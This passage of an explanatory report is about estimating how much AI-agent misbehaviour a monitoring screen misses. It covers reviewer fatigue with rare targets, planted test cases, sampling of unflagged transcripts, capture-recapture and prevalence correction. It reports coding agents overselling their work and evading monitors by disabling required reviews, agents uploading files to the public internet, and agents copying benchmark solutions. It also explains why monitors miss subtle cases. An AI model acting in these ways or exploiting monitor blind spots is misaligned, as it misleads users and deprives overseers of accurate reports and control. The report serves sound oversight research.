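Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the volunteers had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit, and that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves. The experiment was too small to establish that, with ten volunteers in each group. Even with corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% when the tool was rare, although the rise was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect would matter in radiology, because radiologists spend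 30 to 90 seconds on an image and the volunteers took less than three.

Later evidence from breast cancer screening counts against that last point. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had specialists look at the same cancers during their ordinary clinical work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, and in a laboratory session where half did. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, according to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The settings also differed in ways other than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since specialists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

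Miss rates may be far higher for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Differences in how easy the items were to see could explain some of this gap.

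*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of the evidence so far, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates how well people can tell targets from other items from how much evidence they want before they report a target. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently with prevalence. People therefore behave like a classifier with a stricter threshold, which produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

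The true shift may be smaller. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, possibly because researchers published striking results more readily, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. However, the review found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so experience alone may not protect reviewers from the shift.

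### Remedies, including planted cases

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they have not yet looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect. Having two people search has given mixed results.

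One method eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But it produces a false alarm on every picture without a target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect came back. The company's screen has a similar structure, since the classifier picks out suspicious transcripts and a person then makes a yes-or-no decision. So a good classifier doesn't necessarily protect the reviewers from the effect.

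Incentives may reduce the low prevalence effect somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports a smaller effect when people receive rewards, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports the same for intrinsic motivation and for false feedback. False feedback would be hard to justify at work, because it could teach reviewers that harmless transcripts are targets.

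The remedy closest to threat image projection is to show people extra targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

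Becker and colleagues tested whether extra targets work as well spread through the task as in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among letters L. A T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary trials. Some students saw 50 extra trials that all contained a T, which raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Others had a burst of 50 extra trials, half with a T. Both groups found more targets in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra trials, and false alarms remained rare.

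The improvement did not extend to other kinds of target. In the next experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When all the extra targets were Ts, people became better at finding Ts in ordinary trials but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at items that resembled the more frequent of the extra targets but did not inspect more items, which may explain why the improvement was selective. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) similarly found that people missed more targets of whichever type was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same.

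Testing reviewers with planted cases can change what they look for. If every planted transcript contains deleted files, reviewers may get better at noticing deleted files but no better at noticing anything else. Their recall on planted cases will rise, but the company should not assume that their recall on other misbehaviour has risen too.

The benefit is also uncertain in professional work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials did not make breast screening more sensitive than the usual practice of having two people read each image.

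### How many cases to plant

For reviewers, the relevant prevalence is the share of targets in their own queue, which is much higher than the share in the traffic. Ignoring the later filters, the company's reviewers receive 108 flagged transcripts, eight of which (7%) are targets. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer, they would receive about 101 flagged transcripts, usually including one target or none, so prevalence in the queue would be below 1%.

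Now suppose the company plants 100 cases in a single batch of 100,000 transcripts. The classifier flags about 80 of them, and these join the eight real targets and 100 false alarms in the queue. Targets now make up about 47% of the queue. Reviewers who find a target in almost every second transcript will probably be more alert than in ordinary work, which would make the measured recall higher than the company normally gets.

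Fleck and Mitroff's results give a rough idea of the error, but their experiments involved searching pictures, so the size of the effect in reviewing transcripts remains a guess. When volunteers couldn't correct their answers, they found 90% of tools at a prevalence of 50%, 81% at 10% and 69% at 2%. If reviewers behave similarly, a company that measured their recall as 90% in the crowded queue might have a recall of about 80% in ordinary work, or 70% if misbehaviour were several times rarer. Reviewers have more time than the volunteers did and can reopen a transcript, which may reduce the difference.

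The company can reduce the error by planting cases slowly. Two planted cases per batch would raise the share of targets in the queue only from 7% to 9%, but the company would need 50 batches to plant 100 cases. If it needs results sooner, it could plant many cases to test the classifier and the filters, which score each transcript separately, and pass only a few of those cases to the reviewers.

Another option is to plant cases continuously, as airports do. If 5% of the queue is always planted cases, a test no longer differs from ordinary work, and the extra targets may keep reviewers alert. The company would have to vary the kinds of misbehaviour, for the reason Becker and colleagues found, and pay for the extra reading. It would also need to keep a list of the planted cases, hidden from reviewers, so that it can stop an investigation of a planted case before anyone acts on it.

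AI models can also act as reviewers, but there appears to be no published test of whether they miss more targets when targets are rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) addresses a related problem. It examines AI judges that look for hidden intentions, such as political framing, in language models' answers, and uses the precision formula to calculate that precision falls sharply at a prevalence of 5%. The calculation assumes that the judges' recall stays the same, which would be wrong if the prevalence effect applies to AI judges.

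A model that reads each transcript in a fresh session has no memory of the previous ones, so a long run of transcripts without misbehaviour can't affect how it judges the next. It might still require more evidence before flagging a transcript if its instructions mention that misbehaviour is rare, or if it reads many transcripts in one session. The company could test this by giving the model the same planted cases twice, once in batches where half of the transcripts are targets and once in batches where 1% are, and comparing recall.

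### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

AI companies have begun to run screens like this on the AI agents their employees use. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. The main monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, including the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet, among other things, but OpenAI had not detected any sabotage or scheming.

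The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Coverage is one of the factors multiplied to get the screen's recall, but it makes little difference here. Even if misbehaviour were ten times as common in the unmonitored traffic, that traffic would contain only about 1% of all misbehaviour. Recall depends much more on how many of the targets in the monitored traffic reach a reviewer, and on what the reviewer then does.

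OpenAI's evidence on that question was that the monitor had flagged every case employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they had not. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If employees reported only blatant cases, a classifier that misses 40% of subtle ones could still flag every case they reported.

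An OpenAI researcher answered a similar objection when the company published its account. The researcher expected monitors to notice an agent planning to deceive them, because the models' written reasoning was still easy to monitor, and said that testing the monitor against harder cases had become a high priority. Easily monitored reasoning is a reason to expect good recall, but it doesn't establish what the recall is.

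According to GovAI, Anthropic plants transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developer did not intend) might take, and reports how often its monitors flag them. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and Anthropic does not report how many of the planted ones reach a human reviewer. In the running example, an outsider would know that the classifier flags 80% of harmful transcripts, but not that 56% reach reviewers or that 34% are escalated. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about this kind of monitoring.

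GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report what share of the AI systems' outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report what share of planted transcripts the screen sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what share of those transcripts the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make planted attacks similar to the real attacks they represent, because otherwise the shares of planted transcripts are not informative.

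With these figures, an outsider could calculate the screen's recall on planted cases. For the company in the example, recall is 56% times 60%, again about 34%, if it monitors all its traffic. Delay needs its own figure because this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. A screen that finds sabotage after a month has the same recall as one that finds it within an hour, but the damage may be much greater. OpenAI's 30 minutes covers only the time until a case goes to a reviewer, not the time the reviewer takes to decide.

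The share of planted transcripts that reviewers escalate is the figure most susceptible to the prevalence effect, and none of the five recommendations covers the conditions under which a company measures it. Two companies could both report 60%, one from a queue where half of the transcripts were planted and the other from a queue where one in fifty was. The second company's reviewers are probably better at finding rare misbehaviour. A company should also report how many planted transcripts its reviewers received, over what period, and as what share of their queue.

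## Checking the estimated recall against real cases

Recall on planted cases only predicts recall on real ones, even when the planted cases are run through the whole screen. To test the prediction, the company needs to know about real targets that its screen missed, which nobody has found yet. Lawyers face the same problem in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions and usually finds them with keyword searches or classifiers.

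Searchers' impressions of their own recall are a poor guide. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, and people who see mostly relevant results can easily conclude that they have missed little.

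### Reading a sample of unflagged items

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the items that the screen did not flag. Lawyers call this an *elusion test*, and *elusion* is the share of unflagged items that are really targets. If the screen has C confirmed targets and leaves U items unflagged, and a reader finds m targets in a random sample of n unflagged items, then

estimated recall = C / (C + U × m/n).

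The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of guidelines for lawyers, recommends a default sample of 3,400 unflagged documents. Suppose the company's classifier flagged eight targets, all of which reviewers confirmed, and missed two among the 99,892 transcripts it didn't flag. True recall is 80%. If the company reads 3,400 of the unflagged transcripts, the sample can contain zero, one or two of the missed targets, so the test has only three possible results.

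| Missed targets in the sample | Chance | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 29 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 59 | 12% |

The estimated number of missed targets is right on average, but no single test gives a recall estimate near 80%. The usual result, an empty sample, is weak evidence because, by the rule of three, the unflagged transcripts could still contain about 88 targets, which would put recall at 8%.

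Reading more transcripts improves the estimate only slowly. To show that recall is above 50%, the company would have to read about 31,000 unflagged transcripts and find no targets. The unflagged transcripts contain two targets, and a sample of that size would include at least one of them slightly more than half the time. Estimating the number of missed targets to within 50% would take a sample containing about 15 of them. Only one unflagged transcript in 50,000 is a target, so the company would have to read about 770,000 transcripts from a larger pool. The Future Society/IEEE acknowledge that when targets are extremely rare, there may be no sample size that is both manageable and informative.

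Standard sample sizes can hide this problem. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because that is enough to estimate elusion with a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that the margin of error for recall is several times larger, so a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

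Low elusion is also easy to mistake for high recall. The company's elusion is 0.002%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have an elusion of only 0.01%. In a 2013 case about hip implants, a judge learned that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents a keyword search had left out were relevant, and concluded that reading them would uncover a comparatively modest number of relevant documents. The Future Society/IEEE convert these percentages into 85,800 to 207,480 documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant documents. They therefore advise comparing numbers of documents instead of percentages.

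The sample also has to include items that the screen flagged and later rejected. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for legal document review, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read. In the earlier example with losses at every stage, the unflagged transcripts contain only two of the six or seven lost targets, so even a perfect search of them would put recall at about 63%, when it is actually 34%. The company should start by rereading the hundred or so rejected flags, which takes far less work than an elusion test and, in this example, would find more of the lost targets.

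### Reading more where missed targets are likely

If another classifier can rank the unflagged items, a reader can concentrate on those most likely to be targets. This is *stratified sampling*: the tester divides the items into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. To avoid counting the heavily sampled groups too much, the tester gives each item a weight, which is the inverse of its probability of selection. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the weight for a stratum of N_k items, of which the tester reads n_k at random:

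w_k = N_k / n_k.

If the reader finds m_k missed targets in stratum k, the estimated number missed is the sum of w_k × m_k over all strata.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested how much reading this saves. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how accurate their automatic moderation is, and Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall. They simulated a platform with about 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic, and a filter that removed comments containing certain keywords. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but its recall was only 33%. Of the comments it left, 4.1% were toxic.

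The researchers wanted to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, which would put recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. By the usual formula, this requires a random sample of about 2,200 comments. They instead grouped the comments by a separate language model's score, read a few in each group to see how much the labels varied, and then read more in the groups that varied most. The best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. If the model ranks the comments poorly, the method needs more labels, but the estimate remains unbiased because people still assign the final labels.

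The company would need a random sample of about 4.8 million unflagged transcripts to get the same precision, so halving the sample would not be enough. It would need a ranking that put nearly all of the missed targets near the top. Suppose it divides its unflagged transcripts as follows.

| Stratum | Transcripts | Read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Middle scores | 9,000 | 900 | 10 |
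| Lowest scores | 89,892 | 900 | about 100 |

If both missed targets are in the top stratum, the company finds them and estimates recall at exactly 80%. If one is in the bottom stratum instead, the company has a 99% chance of not reading it, in which case the estimate is 8 out of 9, or 89%. In the remaining 1% of cases, the company reads that transcript and counts it as 100 missed targets, which raises the estimated number of missed targets from 1 to 101 and lowers estimated recall to 7%.

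Many missed targets could also remain in the bottom stratum even if the sample from it contains none. With 900 transcripts read, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300 targets there, compared with 88 for a simple random sample of 3,400 that finds none. Stratified sampling is therefore good at finding missed targets that resemble known ones but poor at showing that no others exist. The ranking should come from a different kind of classifier from the one under test, because a similar one would probably give low scores to the same targets that the tested classifier misses.

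### Comparing two detectors

If the company has a second detector, it can also estimate recall without reading any unflagged transcripts. The method, *capture and recapture*, comes from wildlife surveys like the fish count described earlier. Here, the cases the first detector catches take the place of the tagged fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people also use the method to estimate the number of faults in software and articles on a topic.

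Let detector A find n₁ targets, detector B find n₂, and both find n₁₂ of the same ones. If the detectors are independent, A should catch the same share of B's targets as it does of all N targets:

n₁₂ / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁n₂ / n₁₂.

The left side, n₁₂/n₂, is the estimated recall of A. Suppose the company combines ten batches, giving a million transcripts with 100 targets. Its classifier catches 80 targets, and a set of rules that searches the system logs for suspicious commands catches 50. Of these, 40 are caught by both. The estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100, and the classifier's estimated recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Both estimates are correct. The only extra work is reading what the rules flag and recording which detector found each target.

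A single batch would be too small. If it had 10 targets, and the classifier caught eight and the rules caught five, the overlap could be three, four or five by chance. The classifier's estimated recall would then be 60%, 80% or 100%.

The greater weakness is the assumption that the two detectors catch targets independently. Suppose half of the 100 targets are blatant and half subtle. The classifier catches all 50 blatant targets and 30 of the subtle ones, while the rules catch 45 blatant targets and five subtle ones. The totals are still 80 and 50. On average, the classifier would also catch three of the five subtle targets that the rules caught, so the overlap is 45 + 3 = 48. The classifier's estimated recall is now 48 out of 50, or 96%, and the estimated total is 83. The 17 targets missing from that total are among those both detectors missed. If neither detector could catch 20 of the 100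 targets and the classifier caught the other 80, its estimated recall would be 100%.

If the two detectors specialise in different targets, they overlap less and the estimated recall is too low. An overlap of only 30, for example, would give the classifier an estimated recall of 60%. But two detectors that read the same transcripts are more likely to miss the same cases, so the estimate will more often be too high.

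If the company can grade targets by difficulty, it can apply the formula to each grade. In this example, that gives 50 blatant targets (50 × 45 / 45) and 50 subtle ones (30 × 5 / 3). Both figures are correct, although the second depends on only three targets that both detectors found. The company can also run both detectors on its planted cases. If both miss the same planted cases more often than independent detectors would, they probably miss the same real ones too.

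*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), on counting patients with a disease, guarantees independence by making the second search a random sample of the population. For the company, that would essentially be an elusion test and would require as much reading. Using the cautious end of the estimate's range is a precaution that takes less reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to decide when document reviewers can stop. In simulations, a version based on the 95% confidence interval reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less reading.

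### Cases that came to light another way

People discover some real cases without the screen, for example through a customer's complaint, an employee's report or an investigation after something breaks. The company can check whether its screen had flagged each one, which takes almost no work. OpenAI did this kind of check when it compared its monitor with employees' reports.

People who notice problems act as a second detector, and they share the bias towards obvious cases that GovAI warned about. If they report 45 of the blatant targets and five of the subtle ones, as the rules did above, the classifier will have flagged about 96% of the reported cases, although its recall is 80%. More reports of the same kind would not correct this overestimate. Separating the cases by difficulty would correct it, but 20 reports would include only about two subtle cases.

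Routine audits of randomly selected code changes are a less biased source of cases than complaints, because complaints usually follow visible damage and audits can find sabotage that has not yet caused any. The company should record how each case came to light and report recall separately for each source. It should leave out any case that someone reported because of the screen's own alert. If developers have since used a case to improve the classifier, the company should either leave it out or test it on the version that was running at the time.

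Reported cases are more useful when the screen missed them. Even one such case may reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant, and the company can then plant variations of it.

### A study of scanners for benchmark flaws

A study from July 2026 used several of these methods on transcripts of AI agents. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. They built scanners, which are AI models with instructions to read a transcript and look for one kind of flaw:

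- *ground truth access*, where the agent can get at the answer without doing the task
- *tool failure*, where the agent fails because its software or test environment is broken
- *guessing vulnerability*, where the agent can pass by guessing
- *answer format ambiguity*, where unclear instructions can cause a correct answer to fail.

Each scanner gave a score from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that changes whether the agent passes), and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag. The researchers ran every scanner with two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

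The transcripts used to develop the scanners contained few clear flaws, so the researchers made synthetic ones by altering tasks and prompts. Many were hard to use. Agents given the correct solution often ignored it and did the task honestly, so the transcript showed little sign of a flaw. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the solution, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript, but these cases were much less realistic. On ordinary development transcripts, recall for the same flaw was only 53% with GPT-5.4 and 47% with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used the synthetic cases only for development, not in any reported results.

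To measure recall, Mohl and colleagues drew a stratified sample of real transcripts from five benchmarks. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each flaw, and weighted the results to represent all the transcripts. They describe the sample as 742 transcripts, but that number is the sum of the reviews for the four flaws, so a transcript people reviewed for two flaws probably counts twice.

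| Flaw | Transcripts reviewed | Flaws confirmed | Recall, GPT-5.4 (95% interval) | Recall, Sonnet 4.6 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 333 | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
| Answer format ambiguity | 163 | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
| Guessing vulnerability | 79 | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| Tool failure | 167 | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

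Recall ranged from 17% to 93%, so a single figure for "the scanner" would mean little. The false positive rates for these results were between 3% and 16%. At the company's false positive rate of 0.1%, recall would probably be much lower.

Weighting can change measured recall substantially. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of answer format ambiguity, a raw recall of 70%, which is nearly three times its weighted recall of 25%. For both figures to be right, the six cases it missed must have had about seven times the weight, on average, of the 14 it caught.

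The intervals can also be misleading. The researchers calculated them by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the data they had, so the intervals can't account for a kind of miss that the original sample doesn't contain. On the development transcripts, GPT-5.4 caught all 10 confirmed cases of guessing vulnerability, so the reported interval runs from 100% to 100%. But the true rate could be as low as 74%, as with the ten repeats in the lymphoma test.

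The two models' results can also be used to test the capture-recapture method. For ground truth access, GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the flaws, Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%, and at least one of them caught 75%, after weighting, so both must have caught the same 37%. GPT-5.4 therefore caught 37/42, or 88%, of the flaws that Sonnet 4.6 caught, and the method would estimate its recall at 88%, well above the 70% from human review. For the other three flaws, the two estimates differ by at most seven percentage points, though each comparison depends on at most 20 confirmed cases. Using two runs of the same model would be worse, since Mohl and colleagues found that two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed more closely with each other than with Sonnet 4.6.

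The scanners also found some of the problems that earlier audits had identified in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. These included agents copying the official solution from the project's version history. The researchers did not report how many known problems the scanners missed, so this check doesn't give a figure for recall. The check was also limited because they had used other tasks from the same benchmark to develop the scanners.

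### The study's sample sizes

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a tester has to check before concluding that a flaw affects fewer than 5% of them. Their answers, about 75 for human readers and 120 for scanners, follow from the sampling floor. If nobody finds a flaw, the number needed is 3/(pr), where p is now the highest acceptable prevalence. They assumed a recall of 80% for people and 50% for scanners:

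3 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75 and 3 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 120.

Two of the paper's other figures need correcting. For a limit of 2.5%, the paper gives 199 transcripts at a recall of 50% and 99 for a perfect reader. Those numbers fit a limit of 3%, and should be about 239 and 119 for 2.5%.

The paper also states that 100 confirmed flaws would be enough to measure a recall of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, using a normal approximation. The normal formula gives a smaller margin:

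1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07, or 7 points.

The 8.5 matches the lower side of an exact binomial interval, which runs from about 76% to 91%. The larger figure is safer for planning, but it does not come from the method the paper describes.

The researchers confirmed at most 62 cases of any one flaw, short of 100, even with a sample designed to include more flawed transcripts. If 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, finding 100 cases by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts. At the company's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 real targets the same way would mean reading about a million.

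### Errors in the reference labels

All these checks treat a person's judgement as the truth, but people miss targets too. Grossman and Cormack report that in their earlier research, human reviewers of legal documents had an average recall of 59%, ranging from 25% to 80%. Experts also disagree about what counts as relevant. If one expert labelled a whole collection and was scored against another expert's labels, the first would have a recall and precision of about 65%.

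If the reader in an elusion test misses 41% of targets, the number that could remain after an empty sample of 3,400 rises from 88 to about 150. A reader who wrongly labels ordinary transcripts as targets can do more harm. If this happens once in 1,000 transcripts, the sample will contain three or four false targets. Each represents 29 transcripts, so the company will estimate that it missed about 100 targets and that its recall is 7%. A second reader should therefore check every supposed miss, which takes little time with so few to check.

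Checking the positives doesn't reveal targets that the reader overlooked. To estimate how many the reader missed, the company can plant known targets in the sample and count how many of them the reader finds.

Readers should also not know what the classifier decided. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) states that estimates of recall are valid only if the labels are independent of the system under test, a condition that lawyers seldom meet. In the scanner study, people labelled the development transcripts without seeing the scanners' output, but they could see it when they labelled the test transcripts. A reader who sees that a scanner found nothing may look less carefully, and a flaw they both miss would then count as a correct decision by the scanner.

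Showing people the output made sense because Mohl and colleagues report that some flaws were difficult or impossible to find without help. A compromise is to have people label each transcript before they see the output, let them revise the label afterwards, and report recall for both the original and the revised labels.

Some disagreements have no right answer. In one transcript, an agent broke into a website using a secret key it had apparently memorized from its training data. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could determine whether this was a benchmark flaw or a fair use of public knowledge. The company should decide in advance how to count such cases, because one doubtful transcript in a lightly sampled stratum can change the estimated recall more than all the clear transcripts combined.

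The company could mix its elusion sample of 3,400 unflagged transcripts into the reviewers' ordinary queue of 108 flagged ones, so that reviewers don't know which transcripts the classifier flagged. But this would reduce the share of targets in the queue from 7% to about 0.2%, and reviewers would probably miss more of them. Planting 100 known targets in the queue as well would raise the share to about 3% and let the company measure how many targets the reviewers overlook.

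## What few findings, or none, allow one to conclude

Once the company has measured its classifier's recall and false positive rate, it can use the share of transcripts flagged to estimate how common misbehaviour is. If it finds nothing, it can calculate how common misbehaviour could still be.

### Turning a flag rate into a true rate

Some flags are real targets and the rest are false alarms. If prevalence is π, recall r and the false positive rate f, the share of transcripts that the classifier flags is

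g = πr + (1 − π)f.

Solving for π gives

π = (g − f) / (r − f),

or, in words, true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. The company expects to flag 0.108% of its transcripts, so the correction gives (0.108 − 0.1) / (80 − 0.1), which is about 0.0001, or the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

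Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a health survey in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%). In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections (94.1% recall) and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people (a 3.1% false positive rate). Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

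That estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with no infections. If the validation study had found two false positives instead of one, the false positive rate would have been 6.3%, higher than the flag rate, and the corrected prevalence would have been −1%. The correction gives a negative result whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false positive rate. This can happen by chance, or because the false positive rate was measured on people or transcripts that differ from those being tested.

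Many researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when an AI judge that compares reviewers' comments on scientific papers has a flag rate below its false positive rate of 3.2%. Such a zero means only that the flags cannot be distinguished from false alarms.

The standard error comes from a formula with three sources of error. If the tester measures recall on m₁ known targets and the false positive rate on m₀ blanks, and then screens n items, the variance of the estimate is

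[g(1 − g)/n + π²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)².

The first term is the chance variation in the number of flags, the second is the error in recall, and the third is the error in the false positive rate. In the HIV example, the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, so the third term accounts for about 80% of the variance, and testing more pregnant women would hardly have reduced the total.

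For rare targets, the error in recall contributes almost nothing to the formula because π² is tiny. With 100 planted cases and 25,000 blanks, the company would estimate 10 targets in 100,000 transcripts with a standard error of about 28, and more than a third of such estimates would be negative. If reviewers read every flag, f becomes zero and the estimate is still 10, but the standard error falls to between three and four.

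Intervals also need care because, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) object in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, users of the correction often treat the test's accuracy as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for error in the estimated accuracy, but according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. The study of AI reviewers instead used a bootstrap. Each of 10,000 rounds drew a new sample of papers, a new recall and a new false positive rate, then applied the correction again. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

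### A study of real coding-agent sessions

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published flag rates for real misbehaviour by coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The researchers searched about 8,600 sessions for two behaviours. In *overselling*, the agent makes its work look more complete or better tested than it is. In *monitor evasion*, the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a required review before merging its code.

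An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session using a written rubric for each behaviour. Each rubric contained a definition of the behaviour, a decision procedure and worked examples. The model recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether this was a close call and whether the case was severe, meaning that the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

Another model drafted the rubrics from a description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers edited the drafts. They then ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked some of the cases flagged as severe and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. Next, for each severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

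The headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour applies only to sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 of these sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own coding traffic, the figures were 0.0% of 3,671 for evasion and 0.1% of 3,627 for overselling.

These are flag rates, and the researchers did not publish the judge's recall or false positive rate. The table is hypothetical and shows the true rate that a 1.9% flag rate would imply under different assumptions.

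| Assumed false positive rate | True rate if recall is 80% | True rate if recall is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2% | below zero | below zero |

With a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, the true rate would be about 1.1%, and half of the roughly 95 flagged sessions would be false alarms. The researchers would probably have noticed errors that common in their spot checks. A 1% false positive rate would also have produced about 37 flags for severe evasion in the researchers' own traffic, where the judge flagged at most one session. However, many sessions contain no review or monitoring that an agent could evade. If these are more common in the researchers' own traffic, the judge had fewer opportunities to raise a false alarm there.

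Less is known about how often the judge missed severe cases, because the spot checks and the verifier examined only cases it had flagged. Only the small hand-labelled set tested for misses. The researchers also found it hard to detect "lying by omission", such as reporting that code is ready without mentioning that a required review never happened. The true rate on SWE-chat could therefore easily be above 1.9%.

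### When the screen finds nothing

Suppose a screen examines n sessions and reviewers confirm no targets. The screen's sampling floor then becomes an upper limit on the true rate p:

p ≤ 3/(n × r), with 95% confidence.

For ten million sessions without a finding, the limit depends on recall as follows.

| Recall | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 3 million |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 |
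| 1% | 1 in 33,000 |
| Unknown | None |

If a screen's recall is unknown, it could be zero, and the screen would then find nothing however common the misbehaviour is. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised no highest-severity alerts on real conversations in tens of millions of internal coding sessions, but without knowing the monitor's recall, an outsider cannot infer an upper limit on how common misbehaviour of that severity is.

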